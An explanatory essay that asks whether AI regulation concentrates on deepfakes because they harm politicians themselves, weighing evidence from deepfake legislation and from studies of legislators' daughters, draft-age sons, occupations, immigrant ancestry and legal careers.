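# Will AI regulation follow the harms that fall on policymakers themselves?

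## The prediction and how to test it

AI regulation means the laws and official rules on how people build and use artificial intelligence. It could cover subjects from faked videos and automated hiring to the chance that a very capable system escapes human control, but no legislature has time for all of them. The choice of subjects depends partly on policymakers, meaning the legislators, heads of government, ministers, governors and senior regulators who make or block rules.

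Some research outside AI, such as studies of how legislators with daughters vote, finds that these people act differently when a policy touches them or their families. If the same holds for AI, a prediction follows. Politicians are obvious targets for deepfakes, which are realistic images, audio or video, made or altered with AI, of things a person did not do or say. Lawmakers who attend most to what hurts them will work hard on fakes of politicians, and too little on harms that fall thinly on everyone else or that lie in the future. The prediction rests on five premises, and any one of them could fail alone:

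1. Personal exposure, meaning a harm or cost that falls on a policymaker or a close relative, changes what that policymaker does.
2. Changes in individual policymakers alter what whole legislatures do.
3. Policymakers' main personal exposure to AI harm comes through deepfakes.
4. AI laws therefore concentrate on deepfakes of politicians.
5. The effort that goes into those laws comes at the expense of diffuse harms and future risks.

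The case of George Freeman, a Conservative MP and former British minister for AI, seems to fit premise 1 only in part. By his own account, he sided with musicians and performers on protecting identity in 2022, as a minister. A fake video later showed him announcing his defection to a rival party, Reform. In *I was the victim of an AI deepfake*, Freeman recounts that thousands of constituents saw it, that Meta refused to take it down, and that the police told him of a gap in the law. The video may have added urgency to his view, and in PoliticsHome's *As the first MP to be deepfaked* he asks for a fundamental right to identity protection.

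Where exposure does change policymakers' behaviour, it could do so in two ways. Under the self-interest mechanism, they act because they stand to lose, so the effect ends when the exposure ends. An MP who campaigns against fake videos but drops the subject on leaving politics would fit this mechanism. Under the information mechanism, policymakers act because they have learned about a problem, and the effect outlasts the exposure. Freeman's discovery that neither the platform nor the police would help could have this kind of lasting effect. Self-interest also favours laws that narrowly protect politicians, while information could just as well lead to laws that protect everybody.

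Premise 2 depends on the people who control a legislature's agenda, the short list of problems that it is seriously working on at a given time. A focusing event, which is a sudden, visible harm that draws attention to a problem, can put a subject on the agenda. The faked audio that circulated during the British Labour Party's 2023 conference may be an example. Party leaders can also keep a subject off the agenda. According to Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026), a second-hand report based on unnamed sources, Republican leaders in the US House stalled a bill on sexual deepfakes to deny Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez a success before a possible presidential run.

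AI also affects policymakers in ways other than deepfakes of them, which complicates premise 3. Biometric Update reports that fraudsters have used deepfakes of foreign officials to lure US senators into meetings. *AI populism's warning shots*, a 2026 newsletter essay, describes how Ron Gibson, an Indiana councilman who had approved a data centre, woke to 13 gunshots and found a note against data centres at his door. The essay treats the attack as a sign of how ugly AI politics may become. Exposure like Gibson's would be relevant to policy on data centres and political violence, but hardly to deepfake bills.

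Premise 4 requires distinguishing political deepfakes from sexual ones. A political deepfake depicts a candidate or officeholder and bears on politics or an election, as Freeman's did. A sexual deepfake shows a person nude or in a sexual act without their consent, such as a nude image of a schoolgirl fabricated by her classmates. The law firm Haynes Boone counts only one federal deepfake statute in the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate images. This counts against the premise, at least at the federal level.

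Premise 5 relies on two more terms, diffuse harm and future risk. A diffuse harm falls on many people, each of whom loses little or cannot easily tell that anything happened, as when hiring software marks down one group of applicants. Branch (2025), testifying to a House committee for the consumer group Public Citizen, listed automated discrimination, workplace surveillance and large-scale fraud among the harms that AI already causes. Fraud only partly fits this definition, because one victim can lose a lot. A future risk is a harm that has not yet happened on the scale feared, such as a catastrophe caused by a frontier model. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, as OpenAI's GPT-4 was in 2023.

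A catastrophe would harm policymakers along with everyone else, but none of them has experienced one yet. Self-interest should push lawmakers towards rules on catastrophic risk if expecting a loss is enough to move people, but not if they respond only to harm they have already felt. There is some sign that lawmakers take an interest without having felt the harm. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* counts 40 current members of Congress who have publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most mental work), up from a handful in early 2023. But discussing a risk takes little effort, so the count is weak evidence of who would work on a bill.

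Sources also disagree about whether deepfake laws crowd out anything else. *Combatting deepfakes* (2024), a set of policy proposals, presents these laws as a chance to build guardrails that will also work against later AI threats. But *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* argues that some AI rules written without existential catastrophe in mind make it harder to pass rules that address it. Premise 5 requires something like the second view, or at least that legislative time is fixed and deepfake bills use it up.

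### Who has made the prediction

The bluntest version of this claim is in *Arizona's New Anti-A.I. Bill Protects Politicians, But No One Else*, from the Arizona radio station KWCD Country. It quotes an "unspoken rule" that "Politicians only regulate something if it affects them", and applies it to the state's House Bill 2394 of 2024. But the law also protects other people. Under Arizona Legislature's *16-1023. Digital impersonation of candidate or other person; relief; applicability; definitions*, any citizen of the state may sue over a digital impersonation, and damages are available only for sexual deepfakes, and only to people who are not public figures. Candidates do get one advantage in the 180 days before their election. They can seek a quick court declaration that an item is fake without meeting an extra requirement that applies to others, such as showing that it depicts a crime or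 a sexual act, or will do irreparable harm to their reputation.

In Axios' *A shaky first pass at criminalizing deepfakes* (2019), law professor Mary Anne Franks objected that proposals about political deepfakes would not protect the larger group at risk, women whom others place in deepfake pornography. Her objection was about whom the bills would cover and left open why their sponsors proposed them. In Britain, a report covered by Byline Times (2024) raised the opposite concern, warning that after its AI summit at Bletchley Park the government might focus so much on existential risk that it missed the nearer danger to elections.

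*States Legislating Against Digital Deception* (Goldberg, 2025) comes closest to a test. Hayden Goldberg transcribed 25 committee hearings on 10 state bills about deepfakes in campaign advertising and sorted the risks that speakers described into risks to election security, to candidates' reputations, and to voters' access to true information. Some legislators spoke of risks to themselves or their colleagues. A Florida representative said that everyone in the room campaigned and was therefore susceptible. In Idaho, Representative Ilana Rubel told colleagues that her cosponsor had been a victim of manipulated media in his last race.

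Most of the testimony, however, dealt with voters' information, while the text of the bills leaned heavily towards candidates' reputations. This gap is suggestive, but there is little other evidence. All ten bills became law and concern elections, so there are no failed bills or other AI harms to compare them with. Goldberg also does not compare legislators who had suffered a deepfake with those who had not. No direct test of the full prediction appears to have been published.

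### Introducing, voting and enacting

Legislative effort looks different depending on the stage measured. A single member can introduce a bill with little effort, so introductions reflect individual members' concerns fairly well but are a poor guide to what the legislature will do. A vote puts every member on record, but only on bills that the leadership allows to come to a vote. Enacting a bill usually takes majorities in both chambers and the signature of a president or governor.

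The DEFIANCE Act, which Ocasio-Cortez backs, would let people depicted in sexual deepfakes sue those who knowingly make or share them. The Senate passed it on 13 January 2026, but the House had still not voted in late November, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, a web page that records members' positions. The bill therefore counts as a Senate success in a tally of votes but does not count in a tally of enacted laws. Premise 1 is best checked against introductions and votes, and premise 4 against enacted laws.

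### Overweighted compared with what?

Overweighting means giving a harm more legislative effort than a stated baseline would justify. Critics of deepfake laws often don't state a baseline, and there are at least four they could use.

One baseline is that regulatory effort should follow the number of people harmed. Franks's objection relies on this baseline. But it ignores severity, so a renter who paid one wrongful fee counts as much as the woman in UN Women's *When justice fails*, whose faked sexual images reach millions of viewers within hours.

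The *expected damage* baseline multiplies the probability of each harm by the loss it would cause. It is the only one of the four baselines that gives real weight to an unlikely catastrophe, but its result depends on a probability that nobody can measure well.

*Public concern.* *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to talk to the public about AI risk, starts from the idea that policymakers in democracies respond to the public. A legislature that follows its voters' worries is therefore arguably doing its job. But people can worry about harms they haven't encountered. In a survey of 1,403 British adults, *Behind the Deepfake* (2024) found that about 90% were concerned about harmful deepfakes, while about 15% reported having seen them.

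One baseline is what the same legislature would have done if no one had made fakes of its members or their relatives. Only this baseline isolates the effect of personal exposure. Nobody can observe it, so researchers have to approximate it with comparable legislators who escaped the harm. Extra effort relative to this baseline isn't necessarily a mistake, because exposure may have corrected earlier neglect.

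The four can diverge widely, as in this invented example. Suppose a state legislature spends 100 committee hours on two AI harms: 40 on political deepfakes and 60 on tenant-screening software that wrongly rejects renters. Deepfakes have targeted 20 candidates. The software has rejected 20,000 renters at a cost of $500 each, or $10 million in total. Analysts estimate a 2% chance that a deepfake flips a statewide election and $500 million in damage if one does, so the expected damage is also $10 million. In a poll, 40% of residents say they worry more about deepfakes and 60% say they worry more about the software. A neighbouring legislature, identical except that none of its members have been deepfaked, spends 25 hours on political deepfakes.

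| Baseline | Hours justified for political deepfakes | Verdict on the 40 hours spent |
|---|---|---|
| Number of victims | 0.1 | Heavily overweighted |
| Expected damage | 50 | Underweighted |
| Public concern | 40 | In proportion |
| Same legislature without exposure | about 25 | Overweighted by 15 hours |

Small changes in the inputs reverse some of these conclusions. If 200,000 voters saw the fakes and we count each as a victim, the number of victims justifies 91 hours instead of a few minutes. Legislators who talk about voters' information, as most did in Goldberg's hearings, are in effect counting this way. If the chance of a flipped election is 0.2%, expected damage justifies only 9 hours.

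### Rival explanations

Even clear overweighting would not show that policymakers' exposure caused it. Deepfake bills have other advantages, such as costing the state little. The Arizona State Senate (2024) expected House Bill 2394 to have no effect on the state's general fund. A right to sue leaves enforcement to plaintiffs and courts, whereas rules on automated decisions may need an agency to enforce them.

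Organised opposition to deepfake bills is often weak too. CAID, which tracks AI bills in state legislatures, describes deepfakes as perhaps the AI issue with the fastest and most bipartisan response. There are exceptions, such as an early New York bill that Hollywood studios held up, as Axios reported in 2019. But broader AI rules face well-funded opponents. Freeman's second article cites one new group that plans to spend at least $100 million on US candidates and policies opposed to AI regulation, on top of nearly $325 million that other pro-AI organisations and individuals had raised.

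Sympathetic victims can also move legislators who haven't been harmed themselves. Paris Hilton, for example, went to Capitol Hill in November 2026 to urge passage of the DEFIANCE Act (Landers, 2026, *Paris Hilton pushes for law against deepfakes*). Diffuse harms rarely produce witnesses who know what happened to them.

Public concern is a rival explanation as well as a baseline. Boston University's *Big margins support protections against AI-powered "deepfakes" on social media, survey finds* (2025) reports that 84% of Americans surveyed wanted protection against unauthorised use of a person's voice and likeness. In Georgia, where candidates have fabricated statements by their opponents, a poll by The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) found that two-thirds of Republicans and nearly four in five Democrats favoured government action. Such broad support would give politicians a reason to vote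 for a bill even if they had never seen a deepfake.

Legal limits on what a legislature can pass can hide lawmakers' self-interest. The US Constitution strongly protects political speech. Election deepfake bills would probably face strict scrutiny, according to R Street Institute's *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes*. Under that test, a law survives only if it is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling public purpose. Federal judges have stopped two California laws, and Biometric Update reports that this has discouraged other states. Lawmakers who badly want to protect themselves may therefore end up with laws that protect other people. Federal law can also displace state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. If Congress barred states from regulating AI models, the absence of state laws on frontier models would not be evidence of what state legislators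 prioritize.

These rival explanations are easier to rule out for premise 1 than for premise 4. When members of one chamber vote on the same bill, its cost, organised opponents, public witnesses and legal prospects are the same for all of them, so the only rival explanation that still varies is opinion in their districts. A difference between how exposed and unexposed members vote is therefore hard to attribute to the bill itself. Comparing deepfake laws with laws on hiring software doesn't hold these factors constant, because the two subjects differ in almost every respect.

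## Daughters, draft-age sons and votes in Congress

Even among members voting on the same bill, those who have suffered a harm may be more prominent than those who haven't, belong to a different party or represent a different kind of district, and any of these differences could explain a gap in their votes. Researchers have avoided much of this problem by looking at the sex of members' children, over which parents have very little control. Two well-known studies of the US Congress use this approach, one on daughters and votes on women's issues, the other on draft-age sons and votes on conscription. Both are natural experiments, in which chance rather than a researcher sorts people into groups. The result for daughters has not held up, but the result for sons is much stronger evidence that personal exposure changes how legislators vote.

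### Why a child's sex works like a coin toss

Anecdotes about exposure are easy to find, but they are weak evidence that it changes how legislators act. Washington's *Female Socialization* (2006), a working paper later published as a journal article, opens with Senator Pete Domenici, a fiscal and social conservative. After doctors diagnosed his daughter with atypical schizophrenia, he became Congress's leading advocate of equal insurance cover for mental illness. Five of his allies had also suffered mental illness or seen it in their families. The story leaves out any senators who had ill relatives and did nothing, and nobody knows what Domenici would have done if his daughter had been well.

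A child's sex makes a fairer comparison possible because it doesn't depend on the parent's politics, wealth or district. Suppose 200 members of Congress have one child each. About 100 will have a son and 100 a daughter, and the two groups should be alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured. If their votes differ by more than chance would produce, the child's sex is the likely cause.

The link Ebonya Washington finds between having daughters and voting in Congress could have other explanations. Representatives might have chosen the sex of their children, but those in her data were 52 on average in the late 1990s, and the technology to do so did not exist when most of them were starting families. Voters might also prefer candidates with daughters. Washington thinks this unlikely, since 60% of people who said they had voted could not name one of their local House candidates a few weeks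 after the election.

A harder problem is that some couples keep having children until they get a boy. Among such couples, larger families have a higher share of daughters. Washington therefore compares members only with others who have the same number of children. This doesn't remove the problem completely, because the one-child families still include parents who stopped after having a boy. But such couples would distort the results much only if they were common and had unusual politics.

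Luck is a more serious concern. Even if a child's sex is random, the liberals in any one group of legislators may happen to have more daughters.

### Daughters and votes on women's issues

Washington (2008) reported in the *American Economic Review* that each daughter makes a member of the House more likely to vote liberally, particularly on reproductive rights. The study covered four congresses, from 1997 to the start of 2005.

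The 2006 version gives the most detail on the first of these congresses. Its main measure is a score from the National Organization for Women (NOW), a liberal group that picked 20 pieces of legislation and gave members five points each time they took its side. Democrats with children averaged 74 points out of 100, and Republicans with children averaged 11. Members whose children were all daughters scored 12.8 points higher than members whose children were all sons. After Washington adjusted for party, religion, age, the member's own sex and several other traits, the gap was 6.2 points.

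That is a little more than one of the 20 items and about half the 11.3-point gap between female and male members, so the effect would be quite large if it were real. But the estimate was imprecise, and the data were compatible with anything from about 1 to 11 points.

The effect was concentrated in votes on abortion and contraception. Washington also examined 873 House votes on all subjects and found that having daughters was a statistically significant predictor in 62% of the 29 votes on abortion, compared with about 10% expected by chance. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because members who oppose abortion tend to do so every time, so the 29 votes amount to far fewer than 29 separate tests.

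The result seemed fragile in other ways too. Scores from the National Right to Life Committee, an anti-abortion group, showed a clear effect in three of the four congresses but not in the last. Washington found no significant relationship in the Senate, where the direction of the estimate changed from one congress to the next.

The study also did not establish the mechanism. Raising a daughter might make a father more sympathetic to women's concerns, or he might worry about how an unwanted pregnancy would affect his own family. In Yale Alumni Magazine's *The daughter effect*, Washington guessed that the influence came from parents and children spending time together, but admitted having no evidence for this.

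Costa, Greenlee and colleagues (2019), in *Family Ties?*, repeated the analysis for 2007 to 2017 and found no such effect. Once they took party into account, having a daughter did not predict how male members voted on women's issues or which bills they formally supported by adding their names as cosponsors. In the first of these congresses, it also did not predict how willing they were to cosponsor bills that women had introduced.

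Costa and colleagues suggested that party polarisation might be responsible. Party leaders had gained power over which bills came up, who sat on which committee and who received campaign money, so a father whose views on an issue had changed had less freedom to vote on them. Their results on cosponsorship fit this explanation rather poorly. Cosponsoring a bill doesn't pass it, so leaders have less reason to police cosponsorship than votes. If party pressure were hiding a real effect, some of it should still have shown up in cosponsorship.

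Green, Hyman-Metzger and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting a Natural Experiment*, tested the idea more directly by adding the eight congresses before Washington's four and the eight after them, for a total of 20 starting in 1981. If polarisation weakens the effect, it should have been stronger in the early 1980s, when the parties were much less polarised, but it wasn't. Green and colleagues reproduced both earlier results, according to a University of Chicago press release, *Having daughters might not move politicians' votes on women's issues* (2023), but found a positive effect only in the period Washington had studied.

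The effect of daughters on legislators' votes seems to be specific to a particular set of people, not to a particular political climate. In the summary that accompanies their data, Green and colleagues report that the members Washington studied show a positive effect consistently over time, while other legislators show none, or even a negative one. Polarisation, combined with a change in fathering, could explain why the effect appears to rise and then fall. Fathers in the 1980s may have spent too little time with their children for daughters to influence them, and by the time fathers were more involved, the parties had tightened their control over members. But that wouldn't explain the difference between the two groups of legislators.

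The most likely explanation is that, by chance, the more liberal of those few hundred members had more daughters. Most representatives keep their seats for years, so the four congresses Washington studied were closer to one repeated test than to four independent ones. Green and colleagues call the daughter effect a "statistical aberration".

Having daughters may still change people's opinions slightly. *Does having daughters affect political preferences?* (Yang, Johannesson and colleagues, 2026) combined survey data on 156,236 people in 39 European countries and found that those with daughters were more in favour of gender equality. The effect was tiny, at 2.6% of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary) in the paper's 2025 version. By a rough calculation, that would equal about one point on the NOW scale, which is far too little to detect in a chamber of 435 people.

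The failure of the daughters result only slightly weakens premise 1, that personal exposure changes what a policymaker does, because having a daughter is a weak form of exposure. Members who have only sons usually have wives, mothers or sisters, and a vote on abortion seldom threatens a particular daughter at a particular moment. The failure is mainly evidence against the idea that legislators' votes reflect what they slowly learn from family life, at least on issues where the parties are as far apart as 74 and 11.

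### Sons and votes on the draft

Washington told Yale Alumni Magazine that it would be interesting to know whether having sons influenced lawmakers' votes on the draft during the Vietnam War. McGuirk, Hilger and Miller (2023) studied this question in *No Kin in the Game* for the four 20th-century wars in which the United States conscripted soldiers: the two world wars, Korea and Vietnam.

Only men of certain ages could be drafted, so a member of Congress with a 23-year-old son was voting on whether the army could take him, while a member with a 23-year-old daughter was not. McGuirk and colleagues estimate that a man who had registered for the draft had about a 1 in 500 chance of dying in battle. Members themselves were exempt, which some found embarrassing. In the 1917 debate, Frank Clark of Florida said it would be cowardly to send young boys to fight "while our precious hides are exempt".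 The House voted 130 to 86 against an amendment to make members subject to the draft.

The researchers found 248 recorded votes on conscription between 1917 and 1974. They used newspapers from the time to work out which side of each vote favoured the draft, because the text of a measure could be misleading. In 1917, for example, isolationists supported an amendment that would have let the president conscript 500,000 men if too few volunteered within 90 days, because the original bill allowed conscription without asking for volunteers first. Other votes were impossible to classify. Exempting some group of men might protect a member's son or make the army more likely to take him instead.

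This left 140 unambiguous votes, 106 in the Senate and 34 in the House, by 2,287 legislators who had 5,737 children between them. On average, members took the pro-draft side 58% of the time. Thirty-seven of the votes would have changed the age limits. McGuirk and colleagues analysed those separately, with similar results, and used the other 103 for their three main comparisons.

Support for conscription was 7 to 11 percentage points lower among members of Congress with draft-age sons than among those with daughters of the same age.

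A weakness of this comparison is that the gap between members with sons and members with daughters was clear only when the children were still too young for the draft. McGuirk and colleagues also counted these sons as exposed if they were within four years of the minimum age, since they might reach it before the war ended. Among members whose children were already old enough, those with sons were only 2 to 5 points less supportive of conscription than those with daughters, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers' explanation is that an adult daughter may have a husband who can be drafted, so her father is exposed too. The data offer some support for this, because members who had only daughters backed conscription in 61% of votes when a daughter was of draft age and in 67% when none was. But the researchers had no records of who the daughters had married.

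The second comparison avoids the problem by using only members who had exactly one son. In a 1941 House vote on extending the length of service, for example, the draft covered men from 21 to 28, so members with a 28-year-old son can be compared with otherwise similar members whose son was 29 and too old to be drafted. Across the votes, support for conscription rose by 18.8 points once the son was past the upper age limit. The same calculation for members with one daughter gave a change of almost exactly zero. The margin of error for the 18.8 points is wide, running from about 3 to 34, but an effect of zero is unlikely.

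The third comparison follows individual members over time, as their children grew up and as Congress proposed different age limits. A member was 6 to 11 percentage points less likely to support conscription when he had a son of draft age, relative to the change for members with daughters. Fixed traits, such as lifelong pacifism or a district that always disliked the army, cannot explain this difference because they were the same before and after his son became eligible for the draft.

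McGuirk and colleagues also checked whether these fathers had turned against war in general. They identified well-known hawks and doves in each congress, then examined more than 1,800 votes that divided the two camps but did not concern the draft. Members with draft-age sons voted like everyone else, with a difference of about one point at most. These fathers also don't seem to have been following their voters, since those with draft-age sons were less likely to win re-election during the First World War, when the draft was popular.

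The sons study is less vulnerable than the daughters study to the kind of luck that misled Washington. It covers almost six decades, and the estimated effect has the same direction in the First World War, the Second World War and the Cold War. A chance link between sons and dovish politics in one generation of legislators would not produce the same pattern in all three periods, or make the same person vote differently after his son's birthday.

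### Self-interest or information?

A draft-age son could change a member's vote through either of the two mechanisms. The member may want to keep his own son out of the war. Or having a son at risk may lead him to read about casualties, talk to other parents and conclude that conscription is bad for the country.

McGuirk and colleagues separated the effect of information from that of self-interest by looking at how members of Congress voted after their youngest son became too old for the draft. The son's birthday doesn't change what his father has learned about the costs of war, or the risk to other people's sons. A father who voted on that information should therefore keep opposing conscription, or at least change his mind slowly, whereas one who voted out of self-interest should support it again at once.

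Support recovered quickly, with members 12.7 points more likely to vote for conscription one year after their son had aged out than one year before. Their support had not been rising in the years before the cutoff, so an existing trend does not explain the change. The recovery was at least as large as the original drop of 7 to 11 points, so whatever the fathers had learned likely had little or no lasting effect on their votes. In Tufts Now's *How Personal Interest Sways Politicians' Votes* (2024), Eoin McGuirk argues that politicians' ideology is unlikely to change over such a short period, whereas what they personally stood to lose from war certainly did.

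The evidence is not conclusive. In the paper's fullest calculation, the one-year recovery is 12.5 points and significant only at the 10% level, although the figure three years after the cutoff is similar and more certain. The test also cannot distinguish self-interest from attention. A father may think about the draft every day while his son is at risk and then stop, without calculating what he stands to lose, and his votes would change just as they would if he were acting from self-interest. The distinction matters little for the prediction about AI, because either way policymakers' efforts would fade once the problem stopped being personal.

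This test was not possible in the studies of daughters, because a parent's exposure through a daughter doesn't end on a known date.

### When a few votes change the outcome

McGuirk and colleagues found that having a draft-age son affected a member's vote on conscription about as much as belonging to the president's party. Members of the president's party were 11 percentage points more likely to vote for conscription. Whether an effect of this size changes what Congress does depends on how many members are personally affected and how close the vote is.

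Suppose 80 of the 435 members of the House have been exposed to some harm, and that this makes each of them 7 percentage points more likely to support a bill against it. On average, the bill would gain about 6 votes (80 × 0.07 = 5.6), and it would need 218 to pass if every member voted.

| Effect on each exposed member | Votes moved | Support without exposure at which the bill now passes instead of failing |
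|---|---|---|
| 7 points | about 6 | 212 to 217 |
| 11 points | about 9 | 209 to 217 |
| 18.8 points | about 15 | 203 to 217 |

Exposure changes the outcome only within the narrow range in the last column. If 190 members would have supported the bill anyway, it still fails, and if 400 would have, it passes regardless. The example also assumes that there are votes to win. If 77 of the 80 exposed members already supported the bill, at most 3 could switch.

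Some votes on the draft were close. Of the 103 votes in the main analysis, 88 went in favour of conscription, 17 of them by less than 6 percentage points. McGuirk and colleagues estimate that 30 of the 88 would have gone the other way if every member had had a draft-age son, including a 1970 Senate vote on an attempt to end the draft. The estimate assumes that the bills would have stayed the same, which is doubtful because leaders who expected to lose would probably have written different ones.

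### From the draft to deepfakes

Deepfakes resemble the draft in some important ways. The harm falls on an identifiable person, either the member of Congress or someone close to them, and the member can see how a law might help. Partisanship is also less of an obstacle than it is on abortion, since deepfake bills tend to be bipartisan.

The stakes were much higher in the draft votes, however. A father voting on the draft faced the possibility of his son's death, injury or years of military service. A deepfake can humiliate a politician, damage a career or, if it is sexual, cause lasting distress, but it rarely puts anyone's life in danger. An ordinary political deepfake is therefore unlikely to affect votes as much as having a draft-age son did. Threats of violence against members of Congress may be closer to the draft in this respect.

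On the other hand, the fathers were reacting to something that had not happened and probably never would. This matters for future risks because it suggests that the prospect of a loss can be enough to change how legislators vote. But the draft was a near-term danger to the member's own son, and it depended directly on the vote. A catastrophe caused by advanced AI would threaten everyone's children alike, and most members probably see it as neither close nor certain. The draft results are therefore only weak evidence that self-interest will lead Congress to act on it.

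A vote against conscription could keep a legislator's son out of the war, but a law passed after a deepfake has spread can at best get it taken down or deter the next one. A member who has already been a victim therefore gains less from the law than a father did from defeating the draft. Self-interest would then influence votes mainly through fear of future deepfakes, and even politicians who have never been targeted have some reason to fear them.

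The effect of self-interest on votes on a deepfake bill is hard to measure. If the threat of deepfakes moves all members equally, comparing victims with non-victims will show no difference, even if self-interest is the main reason the bill passed. Victims are also not a random sample, because people who make deepfakes prefer famous or controversial targets. And members may be exposed for their whole careers, so researchers cannot check whether their votes change back once the threat ends, as they could when a member's son passed draft age.

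Sexual deepfakes offer a better opportunity. Girls are more likely than boys to be victims, so researchers could compare members who have teenage daughters with members who have teenage sons. Cosponsorship would be a better measure than votes, which are useless if nearly everyone votes yes. But the groups would be small. If each had 80 members and a fifth of them cosponsored a given bill, a gap of up to about 12 points could easily be due to chance, and that is larger than most of the estimates for draft-age sons. A convincing study would need to combine many bills over many years, and preferably include several state legislatures.

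## Jobs, family history, threats and nearby shootings

The studies of legislators' children measured votes, but the prediction about AI is mainly about which problems lawmakers choose to work on. Other researchers have studied those choices through the bills that members sponsor, the committees they join and the subjects they raise or avoid. In this research, the personal connection is often a job, a family history or an investment, which is a looser connection than having a son who could be drafted. These connections are also harder to study, because people choose their jobs and investments.

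Burden (2007), in *Personal roots of representation*, studied how members of Congress dealt with tobacco, school vouchers, and religion and bioethics. Members have usually made private choices on these subjects, such as whether to smoke or where to send their children to school. Burden found that personal factors can matter as much as party or constituency, and that they matter more when legislators act proactively, when the issue is specific and when members are defending the status quo. Personal exposure should therefore affect what members sponsor more than how they vote, because writing a bill is proactive while voting on one that party leaders have scheduled is reactive. A weakness of this kind of evidence is that a member's private choices and political views can have the same cause. For example, the same beliefs may lead someone to attend church and to oppose embryo research, without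 either leading to the other.

### What legislators choose to work on

The most detailed evidence on priorities comes from the insurance industry. State legislatures do most insurance regulation in the United States, and many legislators have had other careers. Insurance bills are technical and rarely interest the public, so legislators are free to follow their own inclinations.

*What Happens When Insurers Make the Insurance Laws?* (Hansen, Carnes and Gray, 2018) examines legislators' occupations and the insurance bills considered in 30 states. According to *How Government Priorities are Shaped by the Professional Background of Legislators*, a Scholars Strategy Network summary of the research, about 2.5% of members in 2011–12 had worked in insurance, but they sponsored a little over 6% of insurance bills. About 48% of their bills would have helped insurers' profits, compared with 42% of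 their colleagues' bills. The researchers read 500 of the roughly 3,200 bills themselves and trained a computer to classify the rest.

Legislatures with more former insurers also spent less time on insurance overall. In the simplest comparison, a legislature with 5% insurers considered about 270 fewer insurance bills and amendments than one with none, against an average of 516. The size of this gap depends heavily on the method. When Hansen and colleagues adjusted for the year and the total number of bills in each state, it shrank to 118 and could have been due to chance. When they also adjusted for party control, lobbying, the size of the industry and how professional the legislature was, it grew to 472. In proportion, the three estimates are reductions of roughly 40%, 15% and 50%. States that elect many insurers probably differ from other states in ways nobody measured, so even the direction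 of cause and effect is uncertain. In an article for LSE, the researchers call the influence of lawmakers' professions "subtle but noticeable".

If the pattern is real, a personal stake can keep a subject off the agenda as well as put it there. A legislator with a job or shares in a technology company might influence AI law mainly through bills that are never introduced. This influence would be easy to miss, because the usual evidence of self-interest is a bill that somebody introduced.

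Landry (2020), in *How Politicians' Occupational Backgrounds Structure Politics*, used a stronger design and a larger sample of almost 20,000 state legislators over two decades. Landry compared members who had represented the same district at different times, so a farming district's interest in agriculture could not explain why its representative sat on the agriculture committee. Members with a background in a field were more likely to get a seat on the matching committee, and this held for every field that had one. They may have wanted the seat for personal reasons, but party leaders may also have chosen them for their expertise.

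Landry then tested whether electing more insurers helped the insurance industry, using measures such as premium tax rates and the number of companies operating in a state. Landry detected no benefit, though the test could have missed a small one. The result is a reason not to assume that legislators who work hard on a subject get the laws they want.

Family experience may also change priorities. *Does Care Experience Affect Policy Interests?* (2019) followed Swedish members of parliament and their use of parental leave. Men tended to become more interested in social policy after taking leave while in office, whereas women's interest was strong regardless of leave. The men's interest was higher after their leave ended, which fits the information mechanism, but they still had young children and therefore a stake in childcare and family benefits. Men also choose whether to take leave, and those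 who do may already be growing more interested in family life.

### Immigrant families, votes and speeches

Some personal connections affect how members vote without changing what they talk about. *Descended from Immigrants and Revolutionists* (Feigenbaum, Palmer and Schneer, 2022) used census records to find where members of Congress between 1915 and 1971, their parents and, in most cases, their grandparents were born. Members with a recent family history of immigration voted for more open immigration policies, and the effect weakened with each generation. Measured on the same scale, family background mattered more than party or the make-up of the district.

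Districts with many immigrants are more likely to elect people from immigrant families, so their voters could explain these votes. Feigenbaum and colleagues therefore compared districts where a candidate from an immigrant family narrowly won with districts where such a candidate narrowly lost, which should have similar voters. The difference in how the winners voted in office remained. The two kinds of winner might also differ in other ways, such as religion or class, but the researchers found no comparable difference in their votes on other subjects.

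The same comparison showed no effect on speeches in Congress about immigration. Members from immigrant families did give more of these speeches, but the number of immigrants in their districts explained far more of the variation. Feigenbaum and colleagues suggest that members speak for their voters and vote more according to their own views. This complicates Burden's finding, because giving a speech is at least as proactive as casting a vote. A politician's speeches about deepfakes are therefore weak evidence of personal motives. Bills are probably better evidence, since they take more work and fewer voters notice them.

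The immigration study also points to group identity as a mechanism, separate from self-interest or information. Among members with the same family history, those whose surnames signalled immigrant origins were even more supportive of immigration. Feigenbaum and colleagues favour group identity as the explanation because having such a surname doesn't add to a member's knowledge of immigration policy. The group could be narrow, since members were more willing to support a bill restricting people from particular countries if their families had come from elsewhere than if they had roots in the targeted countries.

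Politicians may likewise see themselves as a group. A legislator who has never been the subject of a deepfake might back a bill because a colleague has, and Ilana Rubel made roughly this appeal in Idaho. If legislators respond this way, comparing victims with other members would understate the effect of deepfakes on the legislature.

### Lawyers, shareholders and their votes

Money offers a clearer test of self-interest than family history does. *The Role of Lawyer-Legislators in Shaping the Law* (Matter and Stutzer, 2015) analysed 64 votes between 1995 and 2014 on tort law, the rules on when people can sue over injuries and other losses. Most reforms limit these lawsuits or the damages courts can award, which reduces lawyers' income. Fourteen of the votes were in Congress and 50 were in 17 state legislatures.

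Lawyers in Congress were 7.3 percentage points less likely than other members to vote for limits on lawsuits, and lawyers in state legislatures were 6.9 points less likely than their colleagues. Lawyers were also 7.9 points more likely to support state bills that would have made it easier to sue. These effects are similar in size to the effects of having draft-age sons, but much smaller than the party gap, with Republicans about 84 points more likely than Democrats to support limits.

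Matter and Stutzer tested several other explanations:

- **Voters' preferences.** Lawyers who had narrowly beaten non-lawyers were still less likely to support limits than non-lawyers who had narrowly beaten lawyers.
- **Legal knowledge.** Members with a law degree who had never practised showed no clear difference from other members of Congress, although there were only 29 of them.
- **General ideology.** Adjusting for members' overall voting records reduced the gap in Congress only from 7.3 to 6.1 points.

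Members who had recently worked as lawyers were 7.7 points more likely than non-lawyers to favour generous rules on suing, compared with 4.4 points for those whose practice was longer ago or not their main job. This is what the self-interest mechanism predicts, though the difference is modest. However, people who believe in lawsuits may be more likely to become lawyers.

If all lawyers had abstained and nothing else had changed, 5 of the 50 state votes would have gone the other way, but every bill that passed in Congress would still have passed.

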